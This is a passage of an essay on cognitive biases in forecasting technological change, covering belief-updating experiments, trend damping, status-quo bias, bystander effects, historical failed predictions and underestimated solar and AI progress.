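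Li and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a person raises the estimate by a fixed amount after each blue ball. The best fixed amount is 5 points in the system with q = 0.02 and d = 1.5, and 58 points in the one with q = 0.20 and d = 9. Someone who always moves 25 points will overreact in the first system and underreact in the second. Feedback corrects this only if the best response in one round also works well in the next, which is much more true of some systems than others. Technology forecasters face a much harder task than these students, because they may wait years to learn whether a trend really changed, and by then they may be forecasting something else.

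### Trend damping: expecting growth to fade

When people are asked to extend a chart of a rising quantity, they often forecast less growth than the chart shows, even when the trend shows no sign of changing. This is called trend damping. The standard explanation was anchoring, in which people start from the last point on the chart and add too little for the trend.

In one experiment in *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013), 243 people continued straight-line sales charts of various slopes. They forecast too little growth on the steep lines but too much on the shallow ones. Starting at the last point and adding too little can't explain the shallow-line forecasts, because it would never produce more growth than the line shows.

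People also forecast faster growth for the same line when it appeared in a set of mostly steep lines than in a set of mostly shallow ones. That looks like a pull towards the average again, so Harvey and Reimers ran another experiment in which each person saw only one chart. People still forecast too little growth on straight and accelerating lines, and slightly too much on lines that were levelling off.

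Harvey and Reimers conclude that people learn from experience how fast things normally grow, and adjust their reading of a chart towards that rate. They argue that this is sensible because real-world growth usually follows an S-curve, as it does in animal populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies.

Results from statistical forecasting support the argument. In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie tested forecasting formulas on 1,001 real data series. For longer-range predictions, formulas that damped a trend, letting it fade, did better than formulas that extended it in a straight line. A later competition with 3,003 series gave the same result. Damping helps more when the data are noisier, and people do damp trends more on noisier charts.

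Trend damping can look just like exponential growth bias, but a person who damps a trend may calculate correctly and doubt that the trend will continue. Some of the low answers in the 1975 pollution experiment may have been due to damping.

However, a forecaster who damps every trend will do well across thousands of ordinary series but underestimate the few technologies that keep doubling for decades. Damping is an error only if there was evidence at the time that the technology was one of those few.

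Experience seems to change how strongly people damp trends. Harvey and Reimers cite a 1983 study by Gideon Keren, who asked Canadians and Israelis to forecast food prices that were rising exponentially. The Israelis, who had lived with much higher inflation, damped the trend far less. By the same reasoning, someone who has spent a career in computer chips might expect rapid growth to continue where others expect it to fade. That person would see some technological changes early, but would also expect too much of technologies that stall.

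### Weak signals and strong signals

Results from Edwards's bags and Massey and Wu's noisiest urns suggest that conservatism depends on the strength of the evidence. Massey and Wu noticed that in Edwards's own data, people revised their estimates too much instead of too little when the bags were split 55 to 45, which made each chip very weak evidence.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that conservatism got its reputation from experiments with fairly strong signals. In a survey of 21 earlier papers, none of the comparable single-signal experiments used a signal weaker than a 60–40 split. In their own experiment, they gave 500 people two decks of cards, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds. They showed participants one card from a deck chosen at random and asked them to estimate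 the chance that it came from each deck.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but they moved too far after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. In a working version of the study, Augenblick and colleagues summarized the results with a formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Here strength means the natural logarithm of the odds that the card justifies. The table shows what the formula implies for a person with average perception.

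| Correct probability after one card | Answer the formula implies |
|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% |
| 60% | 60.9% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 83% |

The person in the first row has moved almost twice as far as the card justifies, even though the errors at the top of the table look small. If people made that error with every minor news story, their beliefs would swing back and forth for little reason. In another test, participants could buy up to three signals before answering, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

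Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people usually know which direction a piece of news should move their beliefs, but are unsure by how much. They therefore treat it as roughly medium in strength, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. The pattern was stronger among people who had less experience with the task, did worse on a reasoning test or felt less certain of their answers.

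The same pattern appeared when Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as an imaginary game unfolded. The fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to one in the fourth quarter, when it may decide the game.

Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment in sports betting and financial markets, so Augenblick and colleagues used a different test. If people update correctly, their beliefs should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. Uncertainty about an event with probability p is p × (1 − p), and movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. When a market swings from 50% to 60% and back, movement is 0.02 but uncertainty hasn't fallen. One such swing can happen even when traders update correctly, but if these swings occur regularly, traders are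 overreacting.

Prices of bets on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when the outcome was months away and each day's news was little help in predicting it. In the last two weeks before the outcome, they moved only as much as the fall in uncertainty justified, and sometimes less. Sports betting showed the same broad pattern. This matters because the traders had real money at stake, but prices also reflect attitudes to risk, so they are an imperfect record of what people believe.

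### What these results predict about technology

If the laboratory findings carry over to technology, people are likely to underreact in fields where the trend changes often and the measurements are clear, and to overreact to noisy news in fields where little changes.

Suppose the pace of progress in a field changes about once every five years, or with a 5% chance each quarter, and each quarter's data are four times as likely if progress has sped up as if it hasn't. By the urn formula, the chance that progress has sped up is 17% after one quarter, 52% after two and 83% after three. A forecaster who sees the same data but assumes the pace changes once in 50 years would put the chance at only 2%, 9% and 30%. That estimate doesn't pass 50% until the fourth quarter, two quarters later than it should.

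People can also easily overreact, especially in a field where the pace of change rarely shifts. Suppose the pace changes only once in 50 years, and a company announces a promising laboratory result that is 1.5 times as likely if a faster period has begun as if it hasn't. The chance that one has begun is then under 1%. A reader who concludes that it is 10% has overestimated it more than tenfold.

Many fields have some features that encourage underreaction and others that encourage overreaction. Massey and Wu describe two companies that misjudged change. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chip makers moving to an X-ray manufacturing method and shifted significant resources to it, but the industry never adopted it. Neither story fits the predicted pattern neatly, since Schwinn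 was slow to react in what was arguably a quiet industry and Xerox was hasty in a fast-moving one. Xerox's evidence was noisy, though, because rivals' investments are a poor guide to which technology will win. Massey and Wu warn against reading much into such stories.

AI is also a mixed case. The trend has changed recently, but single measurements can be very noisy. METR's estimates, for example, have wide margins of error. Many measurements together show the trend much more clearly, but Augenblick and colleagues found that people also give too little weight to the number of signals they receive. People may therefore overreact to a single impressive demonstration and still underreact to two years of results that all point the same way.

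Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, developed a model in which people simplify whatever they can't fully take in. The model predicts overreaction when a situation is complex. Almost any technology is more complicated than the two urns in Massey and Wu's experiment, so the underreaction they measured could shrink or even reverse outside the laboratory.

The largest difference between the experiments and real forecasting is that Massey and Wu told their participants the values of q and d. Someone forecasting AI or batteries has to estimate from a short history how often the trend changes and how reliable the latest result is, and two careful people can reach different estimates. In the example above, the forecaster who took a year to accept the faster trend may have neglected how often the field changes, or studied its history and concluded that such changes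 are rare.

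## Status-quo bias, motivated reasoning and failures of imagination

In the urn experiments, people knew that a change might come and that they should watch for it. Outside the laboratory, people often don't ask whether a change is coming. They may carry on with what they have, or doubt a forecast because they dislike its consequences. Others rule out an outcome because they can't picture how it would happen.

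### Keeping what one has

Status-quo bias means favouring the present state of affairs more than its merits or its likelihood justify. Samuelson and Zeckhauser first demonstrated it experimentally in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one question, the student has inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and must choose among four investments. Some read that they had inherited money to invest. Others read that a significant part of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and that the tax and fees for changing it were insignificant.

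| Investment | Chosen when the money was already in it | Chosen when nothing was in place | Chosen when the money was already in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Students chose each investment most often when they already held it. Some groups had fewer than 20 students, so individual figures are unreliable, but a simple rule fitted the answers across all the questions. The option already in place got the share it would have had anyway, plus about 17% of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else. Two options that would normally split the students evenly therefore split them 59 to 41 when one was the status quo.

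The bias also appeared when students had made the earlier choice themselves. Acting as an airline's managers, they leased a small or a large fleet for each of two years and could switch between the years for free. Among students who received a gloomy economic forecast for the first year, 43% leased the large fleet. Among those who received a cheerful forecast for the first year and a gloomy one for the second, 57% leased the large fleet in the second year. The groups had only 23 and 28 members, so this is weaker evidence than the investment questions.

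The students had no real money at stake, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same status-quo bias in Harvard employees' choices of health plan and university teachers' choices of retirement fund. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with more than 600 Americans online. The bias reappeared in three, including the one about investments, but not clearly in the fourth, about the colour of a car.

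The participants in these experiments made choices and weren't asked for predictions. A student who leaves the inheritance where it is may have an accurate view of how every investment will do. Chen, the partner who put an 80% chance on software taking over the agency's work and still leased a larger office, may have had the same attachment to the status quo. That would be a business mistake, but Chen's forecast was sound. A forecaster makes an error only by overestimating the probability that the status quo will last. Expecting no change is often a good forecast, so the error has to be shown against the evidence available at the time. Asking people separately what they expect and what they would do shows whether the problem is in their forecasts or their choices.

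Status-quo bias and failures of imagination can overlap in practice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that their questionnaire always listed the alternatives, whereas in daily life people may not notice that they have a decision to make. A firm that never discusses a new technology keeps its old methods without anyone having made a forecast.

### An out-of-date picture of the present

Even to predict that little will change, people need to know what technology can already do. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 Americans online when computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks (*Unaware or Unaccepting*, doctoral dissertation, University of Utah, 2018). Participants could also answer that computers had already done the task or never would. Meikle judged that computers had already done four of the tasks.

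| Task | Year computers did it, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

For each of these tasks, more than half of the participants thought computers would only be able to do it in the future. Meikle attributes this to exponential growth bias, but the experiment doesn't show that this was the cause. The poker victory was only eight months old, and participants who had missed the news would have given the same answer as those who misjudged the growth of computing. The cancer task is also vague. Participants might reasonably have taken it to mean diagnosis that a hospital could rely on, and thought computers couldn't do that yet.

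Meikle then tested whether the public forecast later dates than experts did. He asked 388 laypeople the questions from two earlier surveys of AI specialists. One survey asked about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The other asked when a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, meaning that a questioner exchanging typed messages with it couldn't tell whether a person or a computer was replying.

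| Milestone | Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that can do most jobs | Laypeople | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
| | Experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| One-hour Turing test | Laypeople | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| | Experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

Meikle had predicted that laypeople would expect later dates than experts, but their dates were the same or earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and the laypeople in 2017, after several more years of progress. Only 21 experts, all at a single conference, answered the Turing test question. Still, the results don't support the idea that the public is slower than specialists to anticipate progress in AI. The same sort of people who didn't know what AI could already do expected it to match humans within a few decades.

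One of Meikle's own examples now counts against his argument. At a conference, he asked Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said 2025 or 2030. In a small pilot study, 100 laypeople gave a median of 2055, and Meikle took this as a sign that they would be surprised. In 2026 driverless cars still cover a tiny fraction of American miles, so the laypeople's estimate has so far held up better than Russell's.

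### Doubting what one doesn't want

Motivated reasoning means judging a conclusion less likely because it is unwelcome, or more likely because it is welcome. It distorts people's forecasts, whereas an attachment to the present can affect their choices without changing what they expect.

Meikle's fourth study tried to isolate motivated reasoning. He asked 802 people to compare the intelligence of computers with that of humans or, for half of them, chimpanzees. They estimated how many times more intelligent one was than the other, and how fast computers were improving each year. The questionnaire then calculated what each person's two answers implied. Someone who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Participants rated their agreement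 with the conclusion drawn from their own answers from 1 to 7.

Most people underestimate compounding, so they will be startled by a number like 600,000 whichever animal it concerns. Only the people in the first group also had their own species' standing at stake, so a difference between the groups might show the effect of not wanting to believe.

Agreement averaged 4.29 when computers would overtake humans and 4.54 when they would overtake chimpanzees. The difference is small, about a sixth of the typical spread between people's answers. If we paired people at random from the two groups, the one who had read about chimpanzees would agree more strongly in roughly 54 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.024) because the study was large. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, so neither group firmly accepted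 or rejected the conclusion.

Among the 318 people who had chosen one of the three fastest growth rates, the gap was wider, 4.31 against 4.89. But participants chose their growth rate after reading about either humans or chimpanzees, so which one they read about may have affected who ended up in that subgroup. Participants also chose their own starting points, so people who think computers are much closer to chimpanzees than to humans would have been rating a different prediction, and could have found it easier to believe for reasons unrelated to pride.

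In two other studies Meikle varied the consequences and found larger effects. He asked 639 people how far they agreed with statements such as "by 2060, computers will be able to do most tasks that humans do today". Some read the statement alone, some read that it would free people to pursue their passions, and some read that it would create mass unemployment. Agreement averaged 4.16, 4.15 and 3.66 respectively. This looks like wishful thinking, but each unwelcome version also added a claim that people might doubt for other reasons. For example, the pleasant version of a future in which every car drives itself added that passengers could sleep or watch films. The unpleasant version added that the law would forbid people to drive, which follows less directly from the technology.

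The last study tested Meikle's two biases together. He told 909 people that computers would either help humans in their jobs or replace them, at a slow, moderate or fast rate of growth. People agreed more when told that computers would help than that they would replace humans (4.09 against 3.48), and more when growth was slow than when it was fast. Meikle expected people to resist fast growth more when the future was unwelcome, but he did not detect this effect.

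*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) extended this research. The University of Kansas (2024) article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* described two experiments with several hundred Americans, who again resisted unwelcome implications of growth rates they had chosen themselves. Meikle told the university that motivated reasoning appears most often when the facts are ambiguous. For example, a person with a 40% lifetime risk of cancer might put it at 20% because of past good health.

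That halving would be a serious error if it happened with AI, but the experiments found no effect that large. They measured agreement on a scale, not probabilities or dates, so a shift of a quarter or half a point can't be converted into years. They also leave out bias in the opposite direction. Investors and engineers who would profit from fast progress have a motive to expect it, and some people who fear a technology may overestimate it because frightening outcomes come easily to mind.

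### When everyone else looks calm

People can also suspect that a change is coming and do nothing because nobody around them seems worried. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it.

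Latané and Darley also put ordinary students in the room in groups of three. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. But nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, and only 3 of the 24 students did overall.

Psychologists call the usual explanation pluralistic ignorance. Each student is unsure whether the smoke matters and looks to the other two for a clue while trying to appear composed. Each therefore sees two calm faces and takes them as evidence that two people have considered the smoke and found it harmless. It is sensible to use other people's reactions as evidence, but each student mistakenly counts the others' calm as independent judgement when it is partly a reaction to the student's own calm face.

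Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, applied the experiment to AI in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He argued that a fire alarm is a less reliable sign of fire than visible smoke, yet people leave the building when they hear one. He suggested that they do so because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that no event would give people the same permission to act on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking, because someone could always explain away each new advance as easier than it had looked.

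Yudkowsky also described a conference panel whose famous members agreed that such AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had expressed confidence to sound sober in public, and that his specific question made them consult what they actually knew. This is one anecdote from a participant with a strong view, but asking for a concrete, dated prediction is a good way to distinguish a real forecast from something said to make an impression.

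Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, doubts that fire alarms work this way. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rings, and the person surrounded by actors who don't react still stays put. Grace also argues that societies rarely wait for one decisive signal. People came to worry about the ozone layer, climate change and genetic engineering as evidence accumulated, arguments spread, and a few individuals spoke up early despite the embarrassment.

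The students may have believed there might be a fire but been too embarrassed to act, or they may have taken the others' calm as evidence that there was no fire, in which case their beliefs changed too. Grace notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation. Students who stayed tended to say they had decided the smoke wasn't smoke, though they may have been making excuses afterwards. To find out what people believe about a technology, a researcher would have to ask them privately and compare their answers with what they say in front of others.

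When people keep their views private, showing them what their peers think may help. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, a 2026 paper on pluralistic ignorance, summarises studies in which people behaved differently soon after researchers did this. American students, for instance, had long overestimated how comfortable other students were with heavy drinking.

The comparison with AI has limits. The group result rests on eight groups of students, and bystanders don't always hold back. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, reports a study of video recordings of real public fights in three places. Somebody stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. But a fight is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas smoke from a vent could be steam, and a technology in its early years is similarly ambiguous. However, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill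 Gates had all warned about AI by 2017, so anyone who looked to others for cues would have seen some alarm as well as calm.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Social pressure can't explain why an expert working alone wrongly concludes, in print, that something is impossible. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected such cases in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and sorted them into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the expert doesn't allow for decisive facts that haven't been discovered yet. Clarke also used the second label for people who couldn't see what an invention was for. He often cited the chief engineer of the British Post Office, who said that Americans might need the telephone but Britain had "plenty of messenger boys".

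Clarke's example of a failure of nerve was Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day. In a chapter partly reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke complains that Newcomb "proved" flight impossible when all the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print.

Newcomb's own words are more careful than that. In his September 1901 article for McClure's magazine, *Is the Airship Coming?*, he began by saying the answer depended on new scientific discoveries. He also predicted that the first successful flyer would "carry nothing heavier than an insect" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth*, 2009). Today in Science History collects two later statements. In one, Newcomb called it as good as proved that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could make a practical machine for flying long distances.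 In the other, from 22 October 1903, he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces that would let people fly between continents faster than any bird.

Newcomb therefore allowed for undiscovered facts, but he wrongly thought that flight needed them. Eight weeks after the October article, the Wright brothers flew with wood, cloth and a petrol engine, all known substances and known machinery. Clarke's label fits, although "nerve" may be the wrong word for what Newcomb lacked. Two weeks before the article appeared, the best-funded American flying machine, built by Samuel Langley with government money, fell into the Potomac River on its first launch with a pilot. Newcomb had some evidence on his side, but he seems to have treated the failures of current designs as limits set by nature.

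Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is the other famous case. In September 1933 he told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Yudkowsky describes the remark as a dismissal of fission, but physicists did not discover fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was right about every method he knew of. In 1933, physicists split atoms by firing particles at them. Almost all the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released.

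By Clarke's test this was a failure of imagination, since the decisive fact was missing, but it was avoidable. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled reading a newspaper report of the speech and, within weeks, thinking of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons to split others. He didn't know which element would behave that way, but he saw a possible route and, unlike Rutherford in his remark, allowed that an undiscovered fact might make it work.

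Even people who later made the breakthroughs were slow to expect them. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he built one. But Fermi still allowed a 10% chance, and he kept investigating.

People collected these stories because the experts in them were wrong, so the stories make experts look worse at forecasting than they are. Suppose experts call a hundred inventions impossible or fifty years off, and five of them arrive within a decade. A book of failed predictions would include those five and leave out the other ninety-five, such as a correct dismissal of a perpetual-motion machine.

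Yudkowsky acknowledges part of this problem, accepting that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He claims that experts feel equally far from success whether it is fifty years away or two, so their saying "fifty years" is almost no evidence of the true distance. In terms of Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio would be about one. Checking this requires comparing how often experts say "fifty years" when a technology is near with how often they say it when it is far away. The famous cases cover only technologies that were near. A fair sample would start from a list of technologies drawn up before the outcomes were known and count every dated prediction about each of them.

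### Forecasting an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences were asked when AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth for ever. OpenAI's system proved that, under a smooth outside force, such a flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The official statement of the problem accepts an example with an outside force as a solution. A computer has checked the proof. Live Science's *Why would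 you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A median of 2054 still allows some chance of early success. If the researchers thought a solution equally likely each year until it happened, a median wait of 30 years implies a chance of about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. If they expected AI to improve steadily, they would have put the chance by that date below 4%, because more of the probability would fall in later years.

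Most of them probably had no such calculation in mind. Yudkowsky cites an earlier survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. For a randomly chosen group asked instead about automating every occupation, the figure was 121 years. A reader of his essay suggested that the second group had first dated several particular jobs and then felt obliged to put "all occupations" later than any of them. Whatever the reason, a small change in the questions changed the answer by 77 years, so the 2054 figure may mean little more than "a long way off".

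The question's wording could also have misled them. Someone who hears "a Millennium Prize Problem" is likely to picture a typical one and ask how far AI is from solving it. But six of the seven problems were still open, and AI needed to solve only the one that suited it best. If each had an independent 2% chance of being solved by a given date, the chance of at least one being solved would be about 11%. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2017 that the first impressive tasks AI accomplishes will be those whose difficulty people have most overestimated.

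Todd explained the reasoning behind his own forecast, a 7% chance by December 2027, so we can break it down further. He didn't expect AI to reach the top of the FrontierMath benchmark so quickly, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. If he had given AI a 20% chance of mastering the benchmark in time, and a system that could do so a 35% chance of also solving a famous open problem by the deadline, multiplying the two would give 7%.

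In mid-2025, no public evidence showed that either number was badly wrong. But by the end of that year the best FrontierMath score was 40%, already above the 32% that Todd had forecast for a year later. A forecaster who then raised the first number from 20% to 70% would have had to raise the overall forecast to about 25%. As the scores climbed towards 94% during 2026, the first number would have approached 100% and the forecast 35%, even if the forecaster knew nothing about fluids. In Clarke's terms, setting the second number too low in 2025 was at worst a failure of imagination, since nobody had yet seen what these systems would do with open problems. Leaving the forecast at 7% in the summer of 2026 would have been a failure of nerve, because the scores by then supported a much higher one.

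Almost nobody could have predicted which problem the breakthrough would come on, or in which month. Yudkowsky argues that breakthroughs depend on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else is judging from older information. Navier–Stokes is a good example. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Whoever is right, specialists had a promising approach that outsiders could not read about. A careful outsider could have allowed for such hidden progress only in general, by being somewhat less confident that nothing was about to happen.

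Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's advance in mathematics. He made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, though one success can't show whether he weighed the evidence well or simply tends to expect AI to advance quickly. Marcus's dismissal is easier to judge. A sceptic could have defended a probability of 5% or 7%, but "pure fantasy" implies one close to zero, and the evidence at the time did not rule the result out.

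## How to tell underreaction from justified caution

Marcus's skepticism led him to misjudge one forecast, but skepticism about announced technological revolutions is right more often than wrong. The people who announce them are often selling them or have built careers on believing in them, and much of what they announce arrives late or never. A skeptic underreacts only when the evidence available at the time supports a higher estimate than theirs.

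### How old forecasts turned out

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those fifty years had come true or were on the way to doing so. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had the list rated by a panel of technologists and futurists, who judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

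Scoring a forecast of an event that arrives late requires a rule for how much error to allow. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) allowed an error of up to 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By that rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

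Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the same rule to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found that 47 of 128 technology forecasts, or 37%, had succeeded. For these forecasts, rejecting every one would have been more accurate than believing every one, with a Brier score of 0.37 rather than 0.63 (lower is better). Giving each a 37% chance would have been more accurate still, with a score of 0.23.

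Discounting every forecast equally ignores the fact that some are more reliable than others. Across all the subjects Mullins covered, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, and forecasts based on expert opinion 16% of the time, though nearly all the expert-opinion forecasts came from one 1964 report. Albright's panel found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with under half in other fields. Albright thinks these forecasts did better because computing power was already growing steadily in 1967, and its cost falling steadily, so the forecasters had a trend to follow.

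The rule for judging whether a prediction came true also matters a great deal. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten army scientists scored the predictions from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76, with 0.87 for sensing, communications and command systems and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. These scores are far higher than Fye's, partly because Kott and Perconti used an easier test. A prediction counted as true if a tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if no army had bought it, and half-right predictions earned partial credit.

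None of these reviews counts the technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, an omission that Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation. The reviews can therefore show how often people raise false alarms, but not how often they miss a real change. Wise's results also give sceptics a reason for caution, since predictions that things would stay as they were did no better than predictions of change. It is easier to doubt a particular announcement than to correctly name something that won't change.

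In a 2016 essay, *The Third Transportation Revolution*, John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Five years later they provided almost none. In late 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but driverless cars still cover far less than 1% of the miles Americans drive. People were right in 2016 to think Zimmer's date was much too early, but wrong if they concluded that cars would never drive themselves through a city.

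### Amara's law

Many people would see Amara's law in that history. Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, an American research organisation, said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the wording to 1978 and quotes a similar 1965 maxim by the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider about what people expect of one year and of five or ten.

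Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) traces the pattern to two mistakes. Excited people forget the mundane obstacles that slow a technology's early use, and people also overlook how its consequences compound. Both mistakes are necessary to produce the pattern. For example, if a technology's effect starts at 1 and doubles every year, while the public expects it to grow by 10 a year, then after three years the public expects 31 and the actual effect is 8. The two are close after six years, at 61 and 64, but after ten years the public expects 101 and the actual effect is 1,024. If the public had expected growth of 1 a year, which is what exponential growth bias alone would produce, its forecast would have been too low from the second year on.

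The law fits some cases, but little evidence supports it as a general rule. If it held for dates, short-range forecasts would tend to give dates that are too early, and long-range ones dates that are too late. Among the forecasts in Mullins's sample that came true, early and late errors were about equally common at every forecast length. This is a weak test because Mullins measured when events happened, not how much they mattered, and included no forecast shorter than ten years. About 44% of the forecasts had not come true, so they had no date to compare.

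Recent AI forecasts don't fit the law well either, because many proved too low within a year or two. A defender could reply that the forecasts concerned what AI could do, while Amara was talking about effects. Because the law sets no length for the short run, a defender can usually find a reply like this, and the law is little help in deciding what to expect next year.

### Solar panels and nuclear reactors

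Energy technologies allow a fairer comparison, because analysts have forecast the costs of many of them over the same years. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 scenarios in which nine teams of climate-policy modellers projected how fast the cost of building solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and was below 6% in every scenario. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, that is a fall of 80%, compared with 23% in the average projection.

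The modellers call these figures projections, not forecasts, but people plan with them. The teams had also built caution into the models by setting a floor below which the cost could not fall and a limit on how fast countries could install panels. Real costs repeatedly fell below the floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors, and every one of them pushes projected costs up.

This is a clear case of underreaction, because the evidence was available at the time. Solar costs had been falling since the 1950s. A forecast published in 2010 came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the modellers' projections from the time. It used Wright's law, the rule that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Way and colleagues' version of the method also gives a margin of error. When researchers tested it on past data for 50 technologies, making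 about 6,000 forecasts with only the data available at each date, the errors were about as large as predicted. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, from October 2025, many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

Specialists made similar mistakes when researchers asked them directly. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts for six energy technologies against their 2019 costs. Formulas that extended past trends did better than experts, but both were too cautious. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, a research centre linked to the study, reports that the median forecast was too high for five of the six. All six technologies come from one industry in one decade, when governments were heavily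 subsidising clean energy, so the five errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs at Imperial College London, gave Quartz a social explanation: experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar power's had. The same fear of looking foolish may have kept the students quiet in the smoke-filled room.

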